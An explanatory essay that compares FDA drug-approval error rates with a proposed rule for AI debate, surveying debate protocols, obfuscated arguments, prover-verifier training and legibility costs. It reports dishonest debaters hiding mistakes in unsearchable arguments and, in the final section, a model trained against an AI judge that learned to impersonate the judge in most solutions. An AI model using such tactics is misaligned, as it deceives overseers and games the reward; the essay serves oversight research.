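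| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

These rates follow from the acceptance rule. For pancreatic cancer, refusing a good drug does about ten times as much harm as approving a useless one (0.71 against 0.07), so the FDA should approve any drug with more than a 9% chance of working. For prostate cancer, the threshold is 58%.

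The economists compared their results with the usual 2.5% threshold for a single trial and concluded that the FDA was too strict about deadly diseases and too lenient about milder ones. But the FDA normally wanted two successful trials, and a useless drug has only a 0.0625% chance of passing both. The lowest rate the economists calculated as best for any of the 25 diseases was 1.1%, for chronic kidney disease, so by their figures the two-trial standard was far too strict for every disease they examined.

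### How much should we trust these numbers?

The recommended rates are very sensitive to the assumed chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that for pancreatic cancer, raising this chance from 50% to 60% increases the best false acceptance rate from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a drug that did nothing would pass more often than not. If the chance is 10%, their formula gives a rate of about 9% for a trial of the same size. Experts could easily disagree by that much about the chance that a new cancer drug works.

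The economists would let the FDA estimate these chances itself, because it sees confidential results from every company. The agency has become more open to such estimates, and in 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine an estimate made before a trial with the trial's results. According to *considering some anti bayesian arguments in the context of fda draft guidance* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a medical journal article on the guidance, the FDA treats the starting estimate as information from before the study instead of a subjective belief. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that companies must do more to justify their designs in advance. That should discourage them from choosing starting estimates that suit them, though people can still honestly disagree about what the estimate should be.

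The working paper's measure of lost benefits is a more serious problem. It sets the harm of refusing an effective drug equal to the whole severity of the disease, as if the drug were a cure. Yet the trials in the model are designed to detect a small improvement, one-eighth of the normal variation between patients. If an effective drug for pancreatic cancer removed only a tenth of the disease's harm, refusing it would be about as bad as approving a useless one. For a trial of the same size, the best false acceptance rate would then fall from 27.9% to about 8%, which is still more lenient than the FDA's usual threshold, but by much less.

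The harm from each error also depends on the standard itself. If more than a quarter of useless cancer drugs passed, doctors would have less reason to trust any approval, and patients would benefit less even from the good drugs. Patients who could already buy several doubtful drugs might be less willing to join a trial of a better one. Once an effective drug is on sale, refusing a similar one does less harm.

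Finally, the model assumes that the same drugs arrive whatever the FDA requires. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) raises the possibility that the mix of drugs would change as companies responded to a looser standard.

### When applicants know more than the regulator

Before the final trials, a company usually knows more about its drug than the FDA does, and it will pay for those trials only if it expects a profit. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a standard that looks strict enough can therefore let through many useless drugs. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless has an expected revenue of $5 million, less than the cost of the trial, so it doesn't run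 one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected revenue is $50 million, so the company runs the trial. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

To keep such companies out, the regulator must set the false acceptance rate below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. In the billion-dollar case, that means below 1%.

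Bates and colleagues then estimated what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's standards. They assumed the final trials cost $50 million in total. They chose a low figure because a company that knew its drug didn't work would run cheap trials.

| Standard | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
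|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last standard is looser than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial succeeded and another failed. The 27.9% rate for pancreatic cancer would be far looser. At that rate, a $50 million trial of a placebo would be profitable on average whenever approval was worth more than about $180 million.

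Companies have plenty of poor candidates to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that companies abandon 30,000 candidates for every drug they take into final trials. Suppose we add to the earlier example just 2,000 useless drugs whose owners would apply under a one-trial standard but not under a two-trial standard. With one trial, the FDA would approve 50 of them by chance. Requiring the second trial would then be worthwhile if a false acceptance did at least 0.7 times as much harm as a false rejection, compared with 3.7 times in the earlier example.

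The danger is probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest. As Bates and colleagues acknowledge, companies rarely know for certain that a drug is useless, insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, and a company that knowingly sold a placebo would risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation. But the problem can arise even when companies are honest, if the potential profit is large enough for them to test drugs that are unlikely to work.

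### What a company's spending reveals

By the same reasoning, a company's willingness to pay for a trial is evidence that its drug works. If the trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the company needs at least a 5% chance of approval to break even. Under the two-trial standard, a useless drug passes only 0.0625% of the time, so most of that 5% must come from the possibility that the drug works. In their 2023 paper, Bates and colleagues prove that at most 1.25% of such approvals would be mistakes (0.0625 ÷ 5). If approval is worth $10 billion, the company needs only a 0.5% chance, and the limit rises to 12.5%. The companies' beliefs don't have to be accurate, as long as companies as a group don't lose money on their trials.

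Because refusing a good drug usually does more harm than approving a useless one, the statisticians would tolerate mistakes in up to a quarter of approvals. To guarantee that mistakes stay within this limit, the regulator should divide the trial's cost by the profit from approval and set the false acceptance rate at a quarter of the result. For a $50 million trial, the rate would be 1.25% if the drug would earn $1 billion and 0.125% if it would earn $10 billion. The two-trial standard is stricter than necessary for both drugs, but too lenient for one that would earn $100 billion.

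This advice can conflict with a standard based on the severity of the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo would accept a false acceptance rate of about 5% for Alzheimer's disease. If approval of an Alzheimer's drug were worth $10 billion, the rate based on incentives would be 40 times lower. Desperate patients strengthen the case for a lenient standard, but they also make the drug more profitable, which increases the temptation to test poor candidates.

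### Good drugs that nobody submits

A strict standard also discourages companies with good drugs from applying. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) therefore counts it as a false rejection when a company never submits an effective product. In its model, each company knows how effective its product is and chooses whether to apply and how many patients to test. Companies apply only if their products meet a minimum effectiveness, which depends on the standard. Tightening the standard raises that minimum, so a drug only modestly better than existing treatments may never reach a trial.

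*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) gives an example of how abruptly this can happen. Applying costs 10 and approval pays 25. A tenth of the potential applicants have promising products, with a 70% chance of working, and the rest have products with a 20% chance. If the regulator sets the false acceptance rate below about 16%, nobody applies, so it approves no bad products but no good ones either. Between 16% and 32%, only the companies with promising products apply, and above 32% everyone does. Companies that dislike risk need a better chance of approval before they will apply, so some hold back good products even when applying would be profitable on average.

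In the earlier example of 1,000 drugs, suppose that the cost of a second trial stops companies from testing 50 of the 500 good ones. Patients then lose 85.5 more good drugs under the two-trial standard than under the one-trial standard, instead of 45, and the break-even ratio rises from 3.7 to 7. So the way companies respond can make the best standard either stricter or looser. A regulator needs to know whether a change in the standard would mostly attract drugs that are unlikely to work or mostly bring back good drugs that companies could not afford to test.

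### Rewards that grow with the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the choice between approval and refusal with a license to earn a limited profit, with a higher limit for better evidence. The regulator sets the limits so that a company with a useless drug can't expect to earn more than it paid for the trial. If the trial costs $50 million, for example, the company could choose a test that a useless drug passes 5% of the time and earn up to $1 billion if its drug passes. With a stricter test that a useless drug passes 0.5% of the time, it could earn up to $10 billion. In both cases, a useless drug would earn at most $50 million on average, which only covers the cost of the trial.

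Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to evidence that arrives in stages. They keep a running score of the evidence against the drug being useless. The score starts at 1. If the drug is useless, the score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, whenever the company chooses to stop the trial. The regulator could let the company earn $500 million when the score reaches 20 and another $25 billion when it reaches 1,000. A useless drug would then earn at most $25 million on average from each milestone, or $50 million in all.

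This would let some patients have a promising drug early without making it profitable to test hopeless ones. The FDA cannot cap prices or profits, but it could do something similar by limiting how widely a company may sell a drug. Such limits would be hard to enforce, because doctors can prescribe approved drugs for other uses.

### Why officials may demand more proof

Even an official who knew all these numbers might choose a stricter standard than the formula implies, because the public is more likely to notice a bad approval than the loss of a good drug. Suppose both mistakes harm patients equally, but the public notices every bad approval and only one in five lost good drugs. An official who responds to public criticism will act as if a bad approval were five times as harmful as the loss of a good drug. That is above the break-even ratio of 3.7, so the official will require a second trial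 that does patients more harm than good.

Commissioner Schmidt said in 1974 that Congress's hearings were so one-sided that "the message conveyed by this situation could not be clearer". There were exceptions, though, and Seidman mentions evidence that congressional interest helped win approval for L-dopa, a treatment for Parkinson's disease.

Officials who tried to speed up approvals came under attack. FDA staff told Seidman that one person with the power to block heart drugs had distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972. When managers reorganized the division and moved two heart specialists to other jobs, associates of Ralph Nader accused the managers of endangering patients. Congressional hearings and several official reports followed. The last report, in 1977, found that managers had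 used improper and sometimes unlawful methods to sideline reviewers who were hostile to the industry, but that the industry did not dominate the agency. Their methods deserved criticism, but the investigators never said whether approving more drugs had been good for patients.

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's review deadlines, gives a broader explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the FDA's power rests on its reputation among doctors, companies, politicians and the public for competence and for protecting patients. A bad approval damages that reputation, and withdrawing the drug draws attention to the original mistake. If the agency waits, it can still approve the drug later. Waiting is therefore often the safer choice for the agency, unless patients are organized well enough to make delay embarrassing too, as AIDS patients were.

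Some of this caution may be good for patients. If a scandal would make doctors distrust effective drugs, the regulator should include the resulting harm in *A*, as part of the harm from a false acceptance. The regulator should leave out an official's fear of being called before Congress, because that fear is not a harm to patients.

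## Which arguments would the AI debate rule refuse?

The refusal rule would reject two main kinds of true claim. Some rest on a long chain of steps in which a single mistake would invalidate the argument. Others come from an expert's experience and have no explanation a layperson could check. How many the rule rejects depends on what counts as checking an argument. Researchers have designed three kinds of debate that come close to the rule. One accepts a long chain if a debater can write out every step. The other two can reject a chain of a hundred true steps because a mistake in it would be too hard to find.

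### Why the judge can't just wait for someone to find a mistake

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people instead of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who did not. One of them deliberately defended a wrong answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set a demanding target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

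Early debates did not work well enough, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what they meant by ambiguous phrases. To stop this, the team required debaters to divide their arguments into a few short claims, and each new round focused on one disputed claim. A debater could also question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, played by a teammate who had seen only that part. This exposed anyone who changed their story.

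These rules made evasion harder, but a dishonest debater could still win with an argument too big for anyone to search. The team assumed that an argument was correct if the other debater could not point to a flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano later reported that, as far as they could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they had been studying. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, so the argument had to contain a mistake, but neither knew where. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

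The refusal rule closes this gap by moving the burden of proof to the debater making the claim, so a debater gets no credit for an argument too big to search. Under the team's default, the challenger had to prove a mistake, much as officials under the 1906 drug law had to prove a violation.

The experiments show that people can construct such arguments, but not how often AI systems would. Barnes also acknowledged that the team had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who might have found the mistakes.

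### A number with no factors

The judge can't simply learn to recognize a bad argument of this kind. Barnes and Christiano explain why with the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself, and neither can find any.

The honest debater says it does. Mathematicians have quick tests that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors. The debater reports that RSA-2048 fails such a test, and then defends the test in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and if the lemma is true, no prime number fails the test.

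The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues in two steps that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these steps is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors are. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that one step of the honest argument must be wrong but that it is impossible to tell which.

Dividing the steps further doesn't help much, because nearly every piece of the dishonest argument is true, as is every piece of the honest one. Almost any range of numbers the judge looks at contains no factor.

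Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps and the dishonest one has a single false step. A judge who starts out undecided checks 50 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. An honest argument would always pass this check, and a dishonest one would pass it 95% of the time, so the judge can be only 51% confident that the argument is honest. To reach 95% confidence, the judge would have to check about 950 steps.

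Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that checking the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so a mistake in the proof would probably have come to light. They found no comparable reply in the physics debates. The honest arguments there were also long, and a mistake in any of many places could have ruined them. When the debaters had expanded less than half of an honest argument, it already had about 30 parts.

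### A hundred steps at 99%

Suppose that an honest argument has 100 steps, that all of them must be right, and that the judge is 99% sure of each. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The judge has good reason to believe every step but also to doubt the conclusion. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would need to be about 99.9% sure of each step, and laypeople are seldom that certain about physics. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small final claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

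The 37% figure assumes that errors in the steps are independent. If one misunderstanding would spoil all 100 steps, the conclusion could be as likely as 99%, and if no two mistakes ever occurred together, its probability could fall to zero. The figure also measures only what the chain can establish for this judge. The debater may know the answer is right from having solved dozens of similar problems. A judge who weighed the harm from each kind of error might accept a claim at 37% if rejecting a true claim did nearly twice as much harm as accepting a false one, but the refusal rule doesn't allow for that.

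### What experts know from experience

Barnes and Christiano point out that experts know more than they can prove to a layperson, and this is true even if the layperson doesn't demand certainty. Experts are often right to be 90% confident of an answer without having a checkable argument that would justify that much confidence. They reason with concepts that laypeople lack, which keeps the reasoning short. They often trust a concept because it has worked before, without having derived it from anything simpler. Explaining the concept to a layperson makes the argument much longer. The longer argument may also look nothing like the expert's own reasoning, so the expert may be bad at finding mistakes in it.

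Barnes gives the example of someone who has done many physics problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another will stay clean. That feeling may be reliable, but the person could say little to defend it in a debate. An AI system may have a lot of this kind of knowledge. For example, a system that learns to translate by reading huge amounts of text in two languages, without seeing any translations, could be right about what a phrase means but have no short argument for it.

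The refusal rule need not reject every claim that lacks an explanation. Barnes and colleagues dropped a question about the odd behavior of a slinky, a toy spring, because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation for it. But a judge could have seen clearly what the slinky did by watching a video, without knowing why it happened, just as a clinical trial can show that a drug works when nobody understands how. The rule is most likely to refuse claims that have neither an argument the judge can follow nor a test the judge can observe.

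Refusing to credit experience would also prevent some false acceptances. Doctors' experience led them to trust chaulmoogra oil as well as penicillin.

### Writing out every step

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if a fairly simple search would find any flaw in it. The argument must be short enough to search completely, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make it wrong.

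*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relies on a complete search. One debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the step is right, the first debater wins. An honest argument has no false steps, so it wins. An honest opponent can defeat a dishonest argument by repeating the work and finding a false step.

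*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system must leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods, which is a matter of judgment. A person would normally have to check its verdict on every study. In a debate, the system lists all its verdicts, its opponent disputes one, and the person reads only that study.

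This version accepts the chain of 100 true steps. The opponent has to name a false step and can't, so the judge never has to multiply 99% by itself a hundred times. But this version refuses arguments that are too long to write out. An AI system may answer a question using shortcuts from its training that people can't follow, and justifying each shortcut may take many steps that a person could check. If an argument uses 10,000 shortcuts and each needs 10,000 steps, the written version has 100 million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that for a large piece of software, the debater would have to document how and why every part of the code works.

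When a reader proposed a similar scheme in 2020, Barnes replied that it was close to how debate would probably run in practice. But the scheme gives up much of the original hope that debaters could lead a judge through a small part of an argument far too long for anyone to write down. It also resembles a new drug application, which can be very long, as when Parke-Davis submitted 72,000 pages for ketamine.

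### Winning without finding the flaw

Another approach lets a challenger win by showing that a flaw would be too hard to find.

In the debate over RSA-2048, the dishonest debater claims to know that each range of numbers contains no factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a test of that claim. The challenger secretly picks two large primes, so it knows the factors of their product, and asks a fresh copy of the opponent which ranges contain a factor of that product. If the copy gets the answer wrong, the opponent evidently can't do what it claimed, and its argument about RSA-2048 is worthless. A debater who could answer such questions would pass, so this test might allow some long, honest arguments that other versions of the rule would reject.

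The test requires the challenger to invent problems that it knows the answers to and that the copy can't distinguish from real ones. Some problems, such as certain puzzles used in cryptography, are too hard to invent together with their answers. The copy could also say that it doesn't know the answer. In reply to this objection, one of the researchers said that they would need to show that the invented problems were about as hard as the real ones, and that they did not know how to make the protocol work.

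*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule that does work, at least in theory. It tests the structure of the argument instead of the debater. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and a debater lists 66 such papers. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or not support it, so a challenger who picks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. If the debater had listed only 50, one bad paper would be enough to overturn the claim, and the challenger would have only a one-in-50 chance of picking it.

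Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, which in simple cases is one divided by the challenger's chance of hitting a mistake. The value is 4 when 66 papers support the claim, 50 when only 50 do, and 100 for a chain of 100 steps that must all be right.

Their protocol sets a limit on sensitivity. If the argument exceeds the limit, the challenger points this out and wins at once. Otherwise the challenger picks one of the supporting claims at random, giving more weight to those that matter most, and the debater must break that claim down in the same way. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. An honest debater who stays within the limit always wins. A dishonest one may survive a single debate, but repeated debates will expose the lie. The table gives the approximate number of debates needed for a 95% chance of exposing it.

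| Argument | Sensitivity | Debates needed with one level of claims | Debates needed with three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 4 | 10 | 190 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 150 | 370,000 |
| All 100 steps must be right | 100 | 300 | 3 million |

It might be worth running 300 debates to check a single chain of 100 steps. If each step rests on 100 more, and each of those on another 100, checking them all would probably take too many debates. A limit of fewer than 100 steps would prevent this, but the original chain would then lose before anyone had checked a step, even if every step were true.

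Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind could do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that gives verdicts but can't be inspected. Any such protocol would therefore have much the same trouble with delicate arguments.

They argue that we should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if any one of them were wrong. That is good advice for a literature review, but some claims are hard to support any other way. A program with one security hole is insecure, so even an honest argument that it has none will almost inevitably fail if any part is wrong.

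### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two AI systems different jobs. The prover makes a claim and defends it, while the estimator only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
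4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the judge compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probabilities the estimator has just given for the claim's parts. The prover earns a reward if the two are inconsistent in the direction it predicted, and loses the same amount if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, the judge compares the estimator's probability with a person's verdict. The rewards grow from round to round, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses when a dishonest estimator's probabilities conflict with each other or with that verdict.

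Now suppose that a dishonest prover divides the possible factors of a number like RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor, when one does. Neither the estimator nor the prover can identify that range, so the estimator gives each a 1% chance. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimate is probably wrong by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing and the honest side no longer has to find the factor.

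Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computing power. This soundness result holds even when the prover hides its mistakes in an obfuscated argument. They also prove completeness, meaning that an honest prover can secure a reward whatever the estimator does. But this result requires the prover to know the right answer to every subclaim and to have a stable argument.

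An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't produce a large error about the whole. The claim supported by 66 of 99 papers is fairly stable. If the estimator rates each of the 66 one percentage point too low, the expected number of good papers drops only from 66 to about 65, which is still a clear majority. The 100-step chain is unstable because a dishonest estimator can give each true step a probability of 99%. Each estimate is only one point too low, so the prover gains almost nothing by challenging it, but together the estimates give the true conclusion only a 37% chance of being correct.

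The prover in this example has told the truth throughout but may still lose. When a claim is known only from experience, the prover may be sure of the final answer without knowing the answers to the human-sized subclaims beneath it. In both cases the protocol could reject a true claim. It still protects against accepting false ones, because the soundness proof doesn't require stability.

A prover can sometimes make a delicate argument stable by adding evidence. Suppose it supports each of the 100 steps with three independent pieces of evidence, each 99% reliable, and accepts a step when at least two of the three agree. Each step is then 99.97% reliable, and the whole chain is 97% reliable instead of 37%. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. If all three pieces come from the same flawed source, they will be wrong together. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s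 stability construction* (2026) analyzes this weakness in detail. Shared errors could make a false claim appear well supported, so this remedy for false rejections can cause false acceptances. Drug regulators face the same danger when two trials share a hidden bias.

The proofs have practical limits too. Soundness holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists, and its procedure for constructing one requires knowing the right answers in advance.

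Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to debate questions about long reading passages in this way, with larger AI models as judges. The training did not work. The smallest estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn with current training methods, but they don't think the result refutes the theory. Their models were tiny by current standards, at 1 to 8 billion parameters, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about how a capable prover would fare.

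### Did the new protocol solve the old problem?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the protocol in plain language in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes responded in the comments. Barnes was "really impressed" by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the examples from the original experiments, and called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading".

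Irving agreed. He hoped for more experiments with people and more sets of test questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, asked whether the result should still change most people's minds, since it showed that obfuscation threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that completeness had always been the problem. Anyone can ignore every argument that might be obfuscated and so avoid being fooled. The hard part is recognizing the honest ones. Barnes is right that the protocol doesn't do this for delicate arguments. But it improves on ignoring everything suspicious, because it protects an honest prover whose argument is stable, even if the full argument is too long to write out.

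In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues issued a revision with three additional authors. It corrects an error in the main theorem caused by their definition of stability. Under the old definition, an error about a claim had to be smaller than the largest error about its parts. The new definition lets errors grow by a set factor at each level, but requires more debates. This factor is the same quantity as the sensitivity that Li and colleagues measure. The two protocols therefore protect the same class of arguments, though Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each individual question. Barnes had expected the title to change, but it still refers to avoiding obfuscation, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim in the abstract only that the protocol mitigates it.

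The revision also suggests requiring debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and to use prover–estimator debate for the rest. The rule could then allow long mathematical proofs because, although they are delicate, a computer can check them in full. This division would not help with a long, delicate argument about physics or medicine, where many steps depend on human judgment.

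Nobody has established how many true claims have stable arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and might have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. If so, the refusal rule would reject fewer true claims with better debaters than those debates suggest.

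## How often would the debate rule reject true claims?

Nobody seems to have measured how often the refusal rule would reject true claims. The rate is probably low when a computer can check the argument and the debater has had time to write it out in full. When either condition fails, the rule could reject more than half of true claims. The rule could still be the better choice, because most of the claims it rejected might be false.

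### Two unknown shares

Let *u* be the share of true claims that have no argument the judge can check. Assume that the judge accepts every other true claim, and that dishonest debaters always use uncheckable arguments, because a checkable argument for a false answer would expose the mistake. The false rejection rate is then *u*.

Suppose that half of 1,000 claims are true and that *u* is 30%. The judge accepts 350 true claims and refuses the other 150, along with all 500 false ones. The rule rejects 30% of the true claims, but only 23% of the refused claims (150 out of 650) are true. If *q* is the share of all claims that are true, the general formula for the second figure is

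*qu* / (*qu* + 1 − *q*).

The table gives the share of refused claims that are true for several values of *u* and *q*.

| | 20% of all claims are true | 50% are true | 80% are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 10% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| *u* = 30% | 7% | 23% | 55% |
| *u* = 60% | 13% | 38% | 71% |

The judge can't tell which of the uncheckable claims are true, so the only options are to reject them all or accept them all. If rejecting a true claim does as much harm as accepting a false one, rejecting them all is better wherever the table shows less than 50%. That includes the case where half of all claims are true and the rule rejects 60% of the true ones. If rejecting a true claim does three times as much harm as accepting a false one, rejecting them all is better only below 25%.

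These figures treat each claim on its own. When two debaters defend opposite answers, exactly one of them is right. With *u* at 30%, the honest debater has a checkable argument in 70% of debates and wins. In the other 30%, neither side has such an argument, and the judge knows only that one of the two answers is true.

The assumption about dishonest debaters is the weakest part of the calculation. An uncheckable argument gets no credit under the refusal rule, so a system trained under it has no reason to use one for a false claim. It would do better with a checkable argument containing a mistake that the judge might miss. Suppose that only 50 of the 500 false claims still came with uncheckable arguments. The rule would then refuse 150 true claims and 50 false ones, so 75% of the refused claims would be true. If an auditor concluded from this that the rule did more harm than good, and such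 claims were accepted again, dishonest debaters would go back to using uncheckable arguments, much as a looser drug standard could attract companies with useless drugs.

### The nearest measurements

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives an experimental false rejection rate for ordinary debate, without the refusal rule. Each judge chose between a true statement and a false one, so every wrong choice rejected a true claim. After the debate, human judges still rejected the true statement 42.4% of the time. In a weighted vote of several judges, debate lowered the rate from 54.2% to 34.7%.

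Those rates are high partly by design. The researchers chose unfamiliar topics, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief. Each debater also had only three turns of up to 100 words. Still, the refusal rule would probably not have lowered the 42.4%. Having to check the arguments might have led judges to correct some wrong choices, but the rule would also have made them withhold credit from true statements they had chosen but could not check.

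Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) counted both kinds of error with an AI judge in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic. In three of the five model pairings, adding the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The judge's rejection rate for right answers hardly changed.

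In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and its presence seems to have made the judge less careful. In one pairing, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

An opponent therefore doesn't necessarily make a judge reject more true claims. But these judges could give their best guess, while the refusal rule would have required them to withhold credit whenever they couldn't check a claim. The answers were also unusually easy to verify, since a computer could test every one.

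### What checkable answers cost

Another way to estimate what the rule would sacrifice is to train a model to give answers that a weaker judge can check, then count how many it gets wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognize correct solutions. They then trained a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. They repeated this for several rounds, each time adding the prover's latest misleading solutions to the verifier's training.

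Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable, and people got better at judging them as training went on, but it got fewer problems right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports its accuracy as 60%, against 80% for the model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

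Every grade-school math problem has a short solution that an adult can check, so *u* for these problems is close to zero. The checkable model still lost a quarter of the other model's correct answers, because it failed to find solutions that existed. The tax is therefore not an estimate of *u*. The losses were wrong answers to problems that the model might otherwise have solved, so nobody could have found them by looking for true claims among the verifier's rejections.

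Kim and Lee suspected that the loss came from asking one model to do two jobs. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and then a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form the verifier could check. The translator earned credit for keeping the solver's answer, whether or not that answer was right. With much smaller models than OpenAI's, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school math |
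|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
| Solver with a separate translator | 56.9% |

The translator removed almost all of the tax, which suggests that much of it depends on how people train the model. But the 56.9% shows only that the translator kept the solver's answers. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the rewritten solutions, although they thought the solutions had become shorter and better organized. They also note that their one-model version could not reason privately before writing its proof, which may explain part of its poor score.

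The gap between the judge and the debater matters too. Kirchner and colleagues' method worked when they trained the verifier with about a thousandth of the computing power they used for the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. They couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspected that some verifiers are too limited to check the work. If so, *u* will rise as AI systems improve, unless human judges also improve or get better tools.

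### What happens when models train by debating

Until recently, most debate experiments used models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to play both solver and critic in debates about competition-style math problems. A weaker model, which stayed fixed during training, voted eight times on whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

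Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or another participant. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much longer. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between that model and the solver trained without a critic.

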